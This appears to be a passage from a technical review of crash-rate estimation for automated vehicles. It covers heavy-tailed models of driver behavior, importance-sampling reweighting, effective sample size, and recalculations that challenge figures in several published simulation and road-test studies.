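| Distribution of the residual | Tail ratio, highD | Divergence, highD | Tail ratio, automated | Divergence, automated |
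|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44,000 | 0.31 | 99,000 | 0.49 |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 11.8 | 0.20 | 26.5 | 0.20 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.5 | 0.32 | 7.9 | 0.26 |
| Shifted power law | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

On the highD dataset, the Laplace distribution fits best overall but understates the frequency of extreme behavior in the tail by a factor of 12. The power law fits the tail much better and the whole distribution slightly worse. Choosing by overall fit would therefore favor the Laplace distribution, which is the wrong model for estimating a crash rate.

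The third measure, called log-likelihood, integrates the logarithm of the model's density over a range of values without using the data, so it doesn't measure fit. The normal distribution therefore scores −466.459 on every data set, and a heavier-tailed model tends to score better regardless of how the drivers behaved.

### Wrong shape or wrong scale

The average tail ratio for the normal distribution is 71,000 over all data sets. A standard normal variable exceeds five in magnitude with a probability of 5.7 in 10 million, so this ratio implies that about 4% of residuals lie beyond five. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, at most 1/5², or 4%, of them can lie that far out, and reaching this limit would require all the others to be exactly zero. For MicroSimACC, a set of recordings of Toyota Corollas with adaptive cruise control, the reported ratio of 527,000 implies 30%, which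 is above the limit.

The published ratios may be too high. By the paper's formulas, the Laplace tail beyond five standard deviations should be about 1,500 times as large as the normal tail, but the reported ratios imply 3,700 times. If the Laplace figures are correct, about 1.6% of residuals lie that far out on average, and 12% do in MicroSimACC, which is still three times the 4% maximum for any distribution.

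These shares point to an error in the scale. Chen and colleagues set the standard deviation of the normal distribution to 1 instead of fitting it to the residuals, which assumes that the network correctly predicted the size of its own errors. They also fix the standard deviation of the Laplace and Student's t distributions at 1. Only the power law has parameters fitted to the residuals, so only it can correct a wrong scale.

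The fitted parameters suggest a large correction. All 27 fitted curves have a standard deviation above 1, with a median of about 1.8. The standard deviation is 2.1 for Waymo, 4.6 for MicroSimACC, and infinite for the four curves whose shape parameter exceeds 0.5. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.8 would put about 0.5% of residuals beyond five, nearly 10,000 times as many as the baseline. The wrong scale could therefore explain most of the factor of 71,000. A fair comparison would require refitting the scale of every distribution before comparing the tails.

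The scale also helps explain why two simulators had such different crash rates. Both networks add normal noise with a predicted spread, but NeuralNDE crashed far too often before Yan and colleagues corrected its crash rate, while the network of Chen and colleagues never crashed. A spread that is too wide in NeuralNDE and too narrow in the other network would produce this difference, whatever the shape of the tail. The correction removed surplus crashes, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' suggestion that it was needed because normal noise underestimates risky behavior.

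### Four simulated crashes

Chen and colleagues then simulated traffic by drawing each car's residual from one of the two distributions at every step. Their simulations of human drivers started from scenes in highD. Normal noise produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles. The power law produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a human baseline of about 2. The researchers report that this difference from the baseline is not statistically significant (z = 0.88, below the 1.96 threshold).

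They don't state how many miles they simulated with the power law, but their formula for z allows a calculation:

z = (simulated rate − baseline) / √(baseline × (1 − baseline) / miles)

With rates of 3.1 and 2 per million, a z of 0.88 requires about 1.3 million miles, and thus four crashes. Elsewhere they give the length of a simulation batch as about 10 million km. The same crash rate over longer distances would give a different verdict:

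| Miles simulated with the power law | Crashes at 3.1 per million | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (implied by the reported z) | 4 | 0.88 |
| 6.2 million (one batch) | 19 | 1.9 |
| 35.3 million (as for normal noise) | 109 | 4.6 |

With four crashes, the 95% interval for the crash rate runs from about 0.9 to 8 per million miles, which is too wide to distinguish a model that matches human drivers from one that crashes half or twice as often. Chen and colleagues also report that 80% of the simulated crashes were rear-end collisions. That percentage requires at least five crashes, so it may come from a different set of runs.

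For automated vehicles, the power law gave 1.3 crashes per million miles, against a baseline range of 0.6 to 1.0. If the reported z of 0.75 compares this rate with the upper end, it implies about 6 million miles and eight crashes. Compared with the lower end, the rate would be significantly too high, with a z of 2.3. Chen and colleagues also write that the simulated automated vehicles crash significantly less often than the simulated humans. If the totals are eight and four crashes, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

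The human baseline doesn't closely match the simulation either. It comes from US police-reported crashes, whereas the simulated traffic is based on German highways and the simulator counts every collision.

The result still deserves attention because Chen and colleagues did not tune their model to crash records, yet its crash rate is probably within a factor of about four of the baseline. Without correction, the crash rates from NeuralNDE and the Michigan action tables were much further off. Whether the power law explains this accuracy depends on how the simulated cars came to crash.

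### Accelerations no car can produce

A power law gives every acceleration a positive probability, however large. Suppose the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², an invented but plausible value for a forecast 0.2 seconds ahead. Braking at 10 m/s², about the limit on a dry road, is 100 standard deviations from the mean. A car would brake harder than that once in about 3,200 hours with the parameters fitted to the first highD location, but once every two and a half hours with those fitted to the second, even though R² was above 0.98 at both.

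Small changes in the fitted shape have large effects on the probability of extreme residuals. When Chen and colleagues fix a at 5, the average |k| is about 0.21. Raising |k| to 0.22 nearly doubles the probability of a residual beyond 100.

The simulator draws a new residual every 0.2 seconds, so a single draw of 10 m/s² changes a car's speed by only about 2 m/s. The network then recalculates the expected acceleration and can bring the car back toward normal driving. If two cars are traveling at the same speed 30 m apart, one must change its speed by about 15 m/s for them to collide within two seconds, and doing that in a single draw takes 75 m/s². If the residuals follow a power law, one very large draw is the most likely way to reach a large total, as Huang and colleagues found for sums.

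Chen and colleagues describe no upper limit on acceleration, so some of their simulated crashes may involve maneuvers that need more grip than any tire has. Recording the largest acceleration before each of the four crashes would be easy and would show how many of them do. Capping every sampled acceleration at 10 m/s² would remove the impossible maneuvers, and the crash rate could then fall well below the human rate.

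The distribution is also symmetric, so a car surges forward at 10 m/s² as often as it brakes at that rate. Real cars can't do this. *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026) measured stronger deceleration than acceleration in a driving simulator and attributes this to engine power limiting acceleration, while braking depends mainly on the brakes. If a follower surged into the car ahead, it would count as a rear-end crash even though an error in the noise model caused it.

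Like the action tables, the simulator draws each random deviation independently of the last one. If a single deviation lasted for ten steps, the resulting change in speed would typically be √10, or about 3.2, times as large as with ten independent draws. A model with persistent deviations could therefore produce more crashes without such extreme accelerations. The independent draws, along with the scale and the thin tail, may help explain why the normal distribution produced no crashes.

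### Deriving rare behavior from driver choice

Another approach is to derive the frequency of rare behavior from a theory of why drivers do what they do. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, use bounded rationality, the idea that people choose imperfectly among options of different value. In its basic form, the probability of an action A in state s is

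P(A|s) = exp(λu(s, A)) / Σ exp(λu(s, A′)), summed over all possible actions A′

Here u is the utility of the action and λ measures how rationally the driver chooses. With a large positive λ the driver nearly always picks the best action, with λ at zero the driver chooses at random, and with a negative λ the driver favors low-utility actions.

For a cut-in, Sarkar and Czarnecki use three utilities, for distance, time to collision and speed, each with its own λ. The signs of the three λ values define eight types of driving. For example, a driver with negative values for distance and time to collision and a positive value for speed cuts in fast and close. These types are easier to interpret than a skewed exponential, and a tester can sample more of a particular type. To represent ordinary traffic, the model mixes a positive and a negative λ for each utility, which gives nine parameters.

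They fitted the model to 80% of 74,449 cut-ins from the Safety Pilot data and compared it with the remaining 20%. The correlation between the quantiles of the model and the data was 0.919 for time to collision and 0.98 for distance, and they concluded that the data follow the model. Quantile correlations are insensitive to the tail, however. The exponential and Pareto distributions from the cut-in example have a quantile correlation of 0.994, but their crash probabilities differ by a factor of 12.5.

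The theory doesn't determine the tail either, because the modeler chooses the utility functions. The utility for distance follows an S-shaped curve around a safe gap and is almost flat once the gap is 5 m too short. Cutting in another 10 m closer barely lowers the driver's utility, so the model treats a close cut-in and a near-collision as almost equally likely choices. If the curve kept falling, near-collisions would be much rarer in the model, but the fit to ordinary cut-ins would barely change. Cheng and colleagues make a related objection to noisy-rational models, which use the same formula. If utility falls with the squared distance from the best path, the formula reduces to a normal distribution, with its thin tail.

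Sarkar and Czarnecki also used the model to choose accelerated tests. They defined the rare event as a gap of 1 cm or less while the tested vehicle is still moving, which happened in 5.6 of 10,000 unaltered runs. It happened in about 3% to 4% of runs under their accelerated distribution and a cross-entropy one. They report a speed-up of about 10,000 over plain simulation, but if 4% of the accelerated runs end in the event, the number of runs can fall by a factor of only about 75, even with perfectly equal weights.

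### Letting the extremes set the shape

Extreme-value methods estimate the shape of the tail from only the most extreme observations. The usual version, peaks over threshold, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to all values above a high threshold. For a wide class of distributions, the tail approaches this form as the threshold rises, so the tester does not have to choose between an exponential and a heavier tail in advance.

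In the cut-in example, an exponential fitted to the 1,170 or so cut-ins above 0.5 per second gave a standard error of 15% for the crash probability. Leaving the shape free raises the error to about 27%, which is still lower than the 36% from a direct count and small compared with the factor of 12.5 between the two families.

The advantage disappears as the crash threshold moves beyond the range of the data. If a better vehicle crashed only above 1.5 per second, the recordings would probably contain no cut-in severe enough to make it crash, and the 95% interval from the same 1,170 observations would extend about a factor of ten in each direction.

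In experiments by Huang and colleagues, resampling the data alone badly understated the uncertainty for heavy tails. Extreme-value fits did better, but they could introduce bias because real tails follow the Pareto form only approximately at the thresholds that the data allow. The estimated tail shape was more dependable for identifying the cases in which the uncertainty was likely to be understated and the tester needed more data.

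## Recomputing the estimate under a different behavior model

A tester can sometimes measure how much the estimated crash rate depends on the nominal model without running new simulations. For each case x, a finished accelerated test records the density q(x) from which the tester drew it and whether the vehicle crashed. The nominal model f enters the estimate only through the numerator of the weights f(x)/q(x), so the tester can replace f with another model g and compute a second estimate from the same runs.

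### Replacing the nominal probability

With n finished runs, the two estimates and their difference are

γ_f ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

γ_g ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

γ_g − γ_f ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) [g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)]/q(xᵢ)

Whether the vehicle crashes in case x does not depend on how common x is in traffic, so the crash record stays valid under g. The record applies to only one version of the vehicle, though, because a software update may change which cases end in a crash. After an update, the tester has to run the cases again.

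Both estimates use the same runs, so part of the random error cancels in their difference. If g is an exponential with mean 0.11 per second instead of the 0.1 in the worked cut-in example, the difference between the two crash probabilities has a 95% margin of about ±18% from 1,280 shared runs. Two separate tests of 1,280 runs each would give about ±35%.

In their 2019 paper on evaluation uncertainty, Huang and colleagues multiply each finished result by the new nominal density g divided by the old one, f. Dividing g by q instead gives the same answer and also works for cases to which f gave zero probability. Analysts of financial risk reuse simulations in a similar way. *Sample Recycling Method* (2021) describes the "green simulation" method that Feng and Staum published in 2017. This method pools the output of all earlier experiments and uses the mixture of their sampling distributions as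 the denominator. Computing the ratios usually takes little computation compared with the simulation itself, according to *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022).

The tester must save enough data to compute g(x) later. For a cut-in, that means the speeds, the range and the value of q. For continuous traffic, it means the position, speed and action of every vehicle at every step. The tester can't compute g(x) from a file that holds only the crashes and their final weights.

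### The exponential runs under a Pareto model

In the worked example, the tester drew the inverse time to collision from an exponential with mean 1, and the vehicle crashed above 1 per second. Now let g be the Pareto distribution with the same mean as the nominal exponential, which has a crash probability 12.5 times as high. The weights of three crashes change as follows:

| Inverse time to collision | Weight under the exponential | Weight under the Pareto | Ratio |
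|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 per second | 0.0012 | 0.0081 | 6.6 |
| 1.5 per second | 0.000014 | 0.0010 | 75 |
| 2.0 per second | 0.00000015 | 0.00021 | 1,400 |

Averaged over all runs, the new weights give about 57 crashes per 100,000 cut-ins, the correct value for the Pareto. The exponential needed 1,280 runs for a margin of ±20%. The same runs give about ±14% for the Pareto, which would need about 630 runs for ±20%. The Pareto needs fewer because its crashes are spread over a wider range of values, and the accelerated distribution matches that spread better.

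These figures assume that the tester caps inverse time to collision at 10 per second, which corresponds to a gap of 1 m closing at 10 m/s. Without a cap, the variance is infinite. It depends on the integral of g(x)²/q(x), and the integrand grows without bound because g² falls only as a power of x while 1/q grows exponentially.

The choice of cap hardly matters up to about 70 per second. With a cap of 100, the sample-size formula gives about a billion runs, but the additional variance comes entirely from cut-ins that the accelerated distribution would produce less than once in 10^30 runs. Capping at 10 lowers the Pareto's crash probability by only about 1.5 in 100 billion, so it adds almost no bias. The infinite variance is therefore harmless in this example. It would be a problem if a noticeable share of the crashes lay in the region that q almost never reaches. A tester who plans to compare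 several models can avoid this problem by initially drawing the cases from a heavy-tailed distribution.

### Effective sample size

Reweighting can fail when a few runs carry most of the total weight. The usual warning sign is the effective sample size. For a crash rate, the useful version counts only the weighted crashes vᵢ = I(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ):

effective sample size = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of crashes if they all have the same weight, and is close to 1 if one crash has nearly all the weight. The relative 95% margin of error on the crash rate is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. A margin of ±20% therefore needs an effective sample size of about 90 to 100, similar to the 96 equally weighted crashes needed in plain simulation.

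The 1,280 runs in the example contain about 470 crashes. The effective sample size of these crashes is about 90 under the exponential and 170 under the Pareto. Software often computes effective sample size from the weights of all runs, including the safe ones. Calculated that way, it falls slightly, from about 243 under the exponential to 231 under the Pareto, even though the crash estimate becomes more precise.

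A stricter measure is 1 divided by the largest weight's share of the total. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes it as more conservative because it depends only on that largest share. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), a study of financial losses, records both the effective sample size and the largest share. It warns that weights can be badly concentrated in a finite sample even when the theoretical variance is finite.

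A high effective sample size does not prove that the tests cover all the ways to crash. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* notes that the measure ignores where the runs lie. Take the earlier example in which half the true crash probability comes from cut-ins and half from hard braking, but the tester amplifies only cut-ins. A typical test of 20,000 runs contains 100 cut-in crashes of equal weight and no braking crash:

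| Crashes in the test | Effective sample size | Estimate per million runs (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cut-in crashes | 100 | 5 |
| 100 cut-in crashes and one braking crash | 1.2 | 55 |

The measure looks perfect when the test has missed a type of crash that makes up half the crash risk, and it drops sharply once a crash of that type appears. Reweighting the first test to a model in which drivers brake hard ten times as often would leave the estimate at 5, although the true value would rise to 55. The tester could easily conclude that the frequency of hard braking doesn't matter. Before trusting a result of "no effect", the tester should count the crashes in the test that involve the behavior being changed.

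### Reweighting whole traffic scenes

In the NADE tests that Yang and colleagues describe, the unaltered actions cancel out of the original weight, but they no longer cancel when the nominal model changes:

W_g = Π g(u|s)/q(u|s) over altered steps × Π g(u|s)/f(u|s) over unaltered steps

In a highway test with about 800 random draws, the second product can make the weights very unequal. Suppose each driver's acceleration varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², and the new model raises the average by 0.03 m/s². The average squared ratio is only 1.01 per draw, but over 800 draws it compounds to about 3,000, and the effective number of runs falls by roughly that factor. A change of 0.01 m/s² would reduce the effective number of runs by a factor of only 2.4.

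Changing the probabilities of only a few rare actions can increase the average squared weight less. Doubling the probability of an action that drivers take once in 10,000 steps raises the average by about 8% over 800 draws. Raising the probability tenfold multiplies the average by more than 600, unless the accelerated distribution had already made the action more frequent.

Liu and colleagues calibrate to crash records by rerunning the simulation after each adjustment. They could instead reweight the same runs for several small adjustments, until the effective sample size becomes too small. Reweighting does not need their assumption that crash rates are proportional to error probabilities. If a crash involved two errors and the new model doubles the probability of both, the crash's weight rises about fourfold, with a small correction for the steps without errors.

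### Which modeling choices finished runs can test

| Modeling choice | Can finished runs test it? | Calculation or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Density family, such as exponential or Pareto | Yes | Put the new density in the numerator |
| Parameters within a family | Yes | Put the refitted density in the numerator |
| Dependence between variables | Yes | Multiply each weight by the ratio of the new to the old copula density |
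| Exposure | Yes | Multiply the crash probability by the new number of events per mile |
| Bins of an action table | Yes, if the logs hold exact states | Look up each logged action in the new table |
| Behavior outside the sampled range | No | No run contains it |
| Reactions that the simulation does not allow | No | The course of events would be different |
| Road users missing from the simulation | No | The vehicle never met them |

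Even for the choices marked "yes", a small effective sample size can make the recomputed estimate unreliable. For example, changing from independent variables to a copula with strong tail dependence puts most of the crash probability on combinations of values that an accelerated test designed for independent variables may rarely have sampled.

Reweighting requires the accelerated distribution q to be positive wherever the new model g allows a crash. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states this condition for the original nominal model f, but a test can satisfy it for f and violate it for g. The highway action tables contain no braking harder than 4 m/s², so runs based on them provide no data on the harder braking in a model that allows 8 m/s². One check is to average g(x)/q(x) over all runs, including the safe ones. The average should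 be close to 1, and a stable value of 0.95 would mean that the tests never produce behavior that has a 5% probability under the new model. But a missing maneuver with a probability of one in 100,000 would change the average too little to notice, and it could still cause most of the crashes.

Finished runs can be reweighted for a change in how other drivers react only if they already include the reactions in the new model. In the 2016 lane-change model, the other car holds its speed after cutting in. If a new model lets its driver brake or speed up again, the finished runs can't show how the vehicle under test would have coped. The same applies to a car that replays a recorded path and drives on even if the vehicle under test stops in front of it. In a step-by-step simulation with random actions, however, the other driver will react in some runs and not in others. Reweighting can then make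 reactions more or less common, as long as both kinds of run occur often enough.

Reweighting cannot add a pedestrian or a motorcycle to a simulation that contains only cars. Adding trucks also requires new runs, because trucks brake differently from cars and block the view.

### Refitting parameters and changing the family

Huang and colleagues use finished runs to measure how much uncertainty comes from the limited number of recordings. For the worked example, their method would run as follows:

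1. Draw cut-ins at random, with replacement, from the recorded ones until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Refit the mean of the exponential.
3. Recompute the crash probability from the finished runs, with the refitted density in the numerator.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

A conventional bootstrap would simulate a new set of cases for each refit, which takes about 1.28 million runs in this example, whereas the shortcut needs only the original 1,280.

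Huang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into input uncertainty, which comes from estimating the parameters, and simulation uncertainty, which comes from the finite number of runs. In the example, the fitted mean contributes a standard error of about 2.4% and the 1,280 runs contribute about 10%, so adding runs would improve the estimate more than refining the fitted mean. With 100 times as many runs, the simulation error would fall to about 1%, and further runs would hardly improve the estimate.

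They tested how reliable such refitting is by drawing data from an exponential distribution with a known mean. With ten observations, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean in 85% to 92% of trials, depending on the bootstrap scheme. With 100 observations, they did so in 94% to 95%. They state that the method assumes some set of parameters reproduces the true distribution, which was true by construction in this experiment.

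The method does not account for error from choosing the wrong distribution family. Suppose the recorded cut-ins follow the Pareto, but the tester fits an exponential to each resample. The fitted mean stays near 0.1 every time, so the 95% range for the crash probability runs from about 4.3 to 4.8 per 100,000, while the true value is 57 per 100,000. More recordings would narrow the range without bringing it closer to the true value.

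*Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) describes this as a general gap in simulation research. Most work assumes one distribution family and studies only its parameters, although several families may fit a modest data set reasonably well and lead to qualitatively different results. Closing this gap in accelerated tests takes little extra computation, because the tester can refit every plausible family to each resample, compute a range of estimates for each family from the same runs, and report the ranges side by side. The families must include both heavy-tailed and light-tailed ones, since even ten light-tailed families could agree closely and all be wrong.

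### The Shanghai correction for fitting error

Xu, Zou and Sun (2018), in *Accelerated testing for automated vehicles safety evaluation in cut-in scenarios*, fitted a model to 32,104 cut-ins from the Shanghai naturalistic driving recordings, compared it with the recordings, and adjusted the result. They applied the Michigan filters, fitted the same distribution families as the 2016 lane-change study, and tested the same model of an automated vehicle. The fitted exponential for inverse time to collision has a mean of 0.0647 per second.

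They found that the rate of conflicts converged to one value under the fitted model and to another under the recorded data. Their correction subtracts a term τ from the estimate:

corrected rate = estimated rate − τ

τ = k₁(fitted mean − recorded mean of 1/R) + k₂(fitted mean − recorded mean of 1/TTC)

Xu and colleagues chose the constants k₁ and k₂ using a subset of the recordings. The corrected conflict rate converged to nearly the same value as the rate in the recorded data, and they report a 23% gain in accuracy. This comparison is more informative than the usual convergence check because it involves recorded data.

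The correction depends only on means. An exponential fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method, has the same mean as the data, so the k₂ term is zero no matter how badly the exponential fits the tail. The exponential and the Pareto in the worked example also have equal means, so the correction for them would also be zero, even though their crash probabilities differ by a factor of 12.5.

The data contain enough conflicts to calibrate the constants, but would not contain enough crashes. The unaccelerated test took 10,391 runs to reach its target precision, which implies one conflict per 254 cut-ins, or about 126 conflicts in the whole data set. Even with that many conflicts, the reference rate has a 95% margin of error of about 17%, not far below the reported gain. At the crash rate that the 2016 Michigan study implies for the same type of vehicle, the 32,104 cut-ins would contain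 about 0.2 crashes. Xu and colleagues analyzed only conflicts because they considered the methods and conclusions for crashes and injuries similar. That reasoning does not extend to the correction, because the data contain no crash rate to match.

The distance driven in the Shanghai data is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues report more than 500,000 km, while the project's description gives 161,055 km for the same three years. The first distance implies one cut-in per 9.7 miles, and the second implies one per 3.1 miles. Choosing one distance over the other would change every per-mile rate from these data by a factor of about three, whichever density the tester fitted.

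### Reweighting road tests

Reweighting also works on data from real roads. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, is about comparing software versions tested in different traffic. Suppose a vehicle brakes hard in 5% of cut-ins and 1% of other situations. If cut-ins make up 10% of one test and 20% of another, the same software has a hard-braking rate of 1.4% in the first test and 1.8% in the second.

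The method uses a neural network to turn each recorded scene into a short list of numbers. A second program then predicts from these numbers which test the scene came from. If the predictions are moderately accurate, the method finds the groups of scenes that differ and weights each group by its share in the target test divided by its share in the observed one. If they are very accurate, the method stops, because the two tests are too different for a local correction. The method caps the weights to keep the variance down, and it excludes or adjusts groups that are missing from the observed test.

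Lu and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier's advantage over guessing is half the total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ overall. For the exponential and Pareto distributions in the worked example, this distance is about 3%, so even a perfect classifier would identify the source of a cut-in only 51.6% of the time. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing takes around 4,000 test scenes. With fewer scenes, an analyst would probably detect no difference and skip the correction, although the crash probabilities differ 12.5-fold. The method is much better suited to common measures, such as hard braking or passenger comfort, than to crashes.

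A test of the nominal model should hold the vehicle fixed and change the traffic, as Lu and colleagues do. Few published studies compare crash rates this way across several nominal models. Yan and colleagues found 276 crashes in one highway environment and none in another, which shows how large the differences can be. But their two environments differ in so many ways that reweighting could not separate the causes.

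### Sensitivity in a model of intersection hazards

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) vary the parameters directly instead of reweighting runs. Their model describes a car by eight states, defined by whether it is on an open road or at an intersection, above or below 15 m/s, and braking or not. Braking at 2 m/s² or more counts as a hazard. The car moves between states at rates fitted to recorded driving, and during a hazard it can crash if the perception system misses the danger or the driving software responds wrongly.

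They calculated the probability of a crash within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of uninterrupted driving:

| Parameter varied | Setting | Probability of a crash in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of overlooking a hazard, with otherwise perfect software | 1 in 1,000 | About 0.2% |
| Chance of overlooking a hazard, with otherwise perfect software | 1 in 10,000 | About 0.02% |
| Failure rate of the driving software, with perfect perception | 10⁻⁵ | More than 3% |
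| Failure rate of the driving software, with perfect perception | 10⁻⁶ | Well below 1% |

When both kinds of failure were possible, the result depended almost entirely on how often the software failed after detecting a hazard in time. The delay in noticing an overlooked hazard had a negligible effect. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers can save effort by estimating parameters like this delay only roughly.

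The chosen ranges largely explain why one parameter dominates. In one setting, the software fails 100 times as often after a late detection as after a timely one, but only one hazard in 10,000 is detected late, so late detections add about 1% to the crash rate. If the perception system detected one hazard in 100 late, they would double the crash rate. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on their parameter values.

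Popov and colleagues varied the failures of the vehicle but kept the traffic model fixed, and the traffic model may contain a larger error. The recordings contain 3,111 changes of state from fast driving through an intersection without braking, and only two led to fast braking within the intersection. The fitted rate for this change is nevertheless 1,800 per hour, the highest of the seven possible changes, because it reflects how quickly those two events happened and not how rarely. If the model lets the seven rates compete, as its description suggests, 25% of these changes would lead to this hazardous state instead of 0.06%. They say they initially ignored this disparity.

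If failure rates are per hour, like the other rates in the model, a crash probability of 3% implies that the car spends about a third of its time braking at 2 m/s² or more. Cars in real traffic brake that hard far less often. Recomputing the crash probability with rates that match the recorded frequencies would require no new driving data and would show whether the ranking of the parameters changes.
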